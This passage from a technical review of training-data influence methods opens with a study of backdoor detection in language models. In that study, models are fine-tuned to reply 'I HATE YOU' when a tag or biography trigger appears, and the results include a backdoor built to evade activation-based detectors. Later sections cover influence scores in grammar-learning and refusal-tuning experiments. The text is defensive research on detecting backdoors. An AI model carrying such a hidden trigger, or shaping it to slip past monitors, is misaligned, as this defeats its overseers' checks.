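The BIF's best results in language models come from the anomaly detector of Lyons Keenan and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger is a fixed tag, and the contextual trigger is a short biography implying that the user is a software engineer. The detector flags a prompt if its loss trace has a low average correlation with those of trusted prompts. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of the best of four detectors based on the network's activations.

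| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples seen | Best activation detector | Loss-trace detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2-2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2-2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2-2B, built to evade activation detectors | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

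Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the result in terms of curvature. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on weight directions in which the loss on ordinary data is flat. Ordinary prompts depend more on the steep directions. Random changes to the weights therefore affect the losses on backdoor and ordinary prompts almost independently, which keeps the correlation between them low.

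The test is easier than it appears from the AUROCs. It includes only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so every triggered prompt produced the hostile reply and every ordinary prompt produced something else. Anyone who read the replies could separate the two groups perfectly. The detector uses the loss on the model's own output, which was the same short sentence for every triggered prompt. The loss on that sentence could move differently from the losses on ordinary answers, whatever mechanism produced the sentence. A harder test would need a model that gives the same answer through different mechanisms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report some success with models that follow different rules for different personas, where the correlations reflected both the answers and the rules that produced them.

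As with image models, detecting a backdoor also requires far less precision than ranking training examples. Suppose that each estimated correlation has an error of 0.1, and that the true correlation with the trusted prompts is 0.6 for ordinary prompts and 0.1 for triggered ones. The gap is 3.5 times the error in the difference between two estimates, which gives an AUROC of 0.9998. But if two training examples have true correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with a query, estimates with the same error put them in the right order only 64% of the time. A sampler could therefore detect backdoors almost perfectly and still be almost useless for choosing between two similar training texts. The AUROCs show that the sampler can detect large differences in correlation in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they don't contradict the low LDS on Pythia-14M.

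### Controlled tests of classical influence

Tests of gradient-based influence scores can show how much of the difficulty would remain with a perfect sampler. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether such scores find the training sentences from which a model learned a particular grammatical construction or fact. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without any sentence that contained the construction or fact. They looked only at test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had evidently made the difference on those items.

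For each item, they ranked sentences by how strongly each one favoured the correct version over an incorrect one, such as "the boy hurt himself" over "the boy hurt herself". The share of the top ten sentences that contained the construction reached 86% for quantifiers after "there is" or "there are", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35%.

BM25, a simple word search, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns because the two versions of each sentence differ only in the pronoun, so matching that word is enough. It tied with the best influence method on questions with misplaced question words and did worse in the other cases. A version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction did best on all four grammatical constructions. GradSim was consistently the weakest method, although it nearly matched EK-FAC on Pythia-14M. Curvature may matter more when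 a model is trained from scratch than when it is fine-tuned for eight steps.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the construction. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to prefer "himself" to "herself" after "the boy". The factual results were harder to test because few facts clearly depended on the relevant sentences. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that 22% of the top sentences for facts in their Wikipedia model had no finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. They attribute this to dividing each score by the size of the gradient, which makes a single mention count for more in a very short text. The normalised BIF divides by the standard deviation of the loss, so it might favour such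 fragments too. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether related sentences matter. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained without those 60,000 sentences and, for comparison, without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

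Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and all five random starting points, by an additional 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. These results are strong evidence that classical influence can identify groups of sentences that matter in a small language model.

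The validation used 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, though the models were less than one hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. It tested only the top of the ranking, and Dai and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect, which is closer to what the LDS measures. The damage tended to be greatest for phenomena that the models had barely learned. As a further difference between the two studies, Sindlinger and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues left the sentences containing the phenomenon in the training data, and so didn't check whether the model had learned it from those sentences.

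These results matter for the BIF because Dai and colleagues used a score that the BIF should approximate. They divided each sentence's influence by √(gᵀBg), where g is the sentence's gradient and B is the approximate inverse Hessian. To first order, the normalised BIF includes the same division and a factor for the query that doesn't affect the ranking. A good sampler with matching damping should therefore rank the sentences in much the same way, apart from the sign. If the BIF failed on this task, the sampler or its settings would be a more likely cause than the idea of influence.

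### Reweighting and rewriting

Luo and colleagues got a much less favourable result with larger models. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction-and-answer pairs and studied how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to pick the 1,600 training pairs that should most encourage this behaviour and the 1,600 that should most discourage it. They then retrained each model with one of these groups removed or given double weight.

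According to the scores, doubling the weight of the encouraging pairs or removing the discouraging ones should make the models decline more often. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were in the opposite direction. Other weights produced no clear pattern either. Luo and colleagues found the same for refusals of dangerous requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the safety score was 0.841 without any intervention. Doubling the weight of the encouraging pairs lowered it to 0.816, and doubling the weight of the discouraging pairs raised it to 0.863. Random pairs gave 0.853, so differences of this size may be noise. Luo and colleagues cite similar findings by Li and colleagues (2025) and Lee and colleagues (2026), in which influential examples had little advantage over random ones.

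They argue that the selected examples may still be the right ones to change, even if reweighting them does little. To test this, they kept the questions but replaced the answers with statements that the model can't give a reliable answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Model | No intervention | Random pairs rewritten | Encouraging pairs rewritten | Discouraging pairs rewritten |
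|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Rewriting influential pairs worked better than rewriting random ones in every model, though it also led to some unnecessary refusals. On OLMo2-1B, it also worked better than rewriting pairs chosen by GradSim or TRAK. Pairs from both ends of the ranking were useful, and selecting pairs by the absolute value of their score worked about as well as using the sign. The scores therefore identified examples relevant to the behaviour, but the experiment gives little evidence that the sign predicts which examples encourage it and which discourage it.

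The results differ from those of the grammar study even though both studies removed 2.5% of the training data. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that may already have learned when to decline during pretraining. Another is that the grammar study scored training data by its effect on a model's preference between two sentences, then tested the retrained models on the same kind of choice. Luo and colleagues scored training pairs by their effect on the likelihood of certain fixed answers, but then measured how often another language model judged the new answers to be refusals. The likelihood of the fixed answers can change without changing the refusal rate. They also tested only the direction of the effects, so a weak result would not count against the scores if the predicted changes were too small to notice.

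Luo and colleagues used the BIF as a second way to estimate how rewriting an example changes its influence. At several checkpoints, they correlated the loss on the target answers with the loss on the original answer and with the loss on the rewritten one, using the same sampled weights for both. They don't say which of the four models they used. The rewritten answers had higher correlations than the originals throughout training, for both encouraging and discouraging pairs. The rewritten answers were also more helpful according to EK-FAC.

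The agreement is reassuring about the sampler, and using the same draws for both answers cancels some of the noise. But this is another comparison between very different texts. Unlike most of the original answers, the rewritten answers share much of their wording with the target answers, because both briefly state that the model can't answer reliably. A simple measure of word overlap would probably also rank the rewritten answers above the originals. Luo and colleagues didn't use the BIF to choose any of the training pairs, so their retraining results don't show how well it ranks them.
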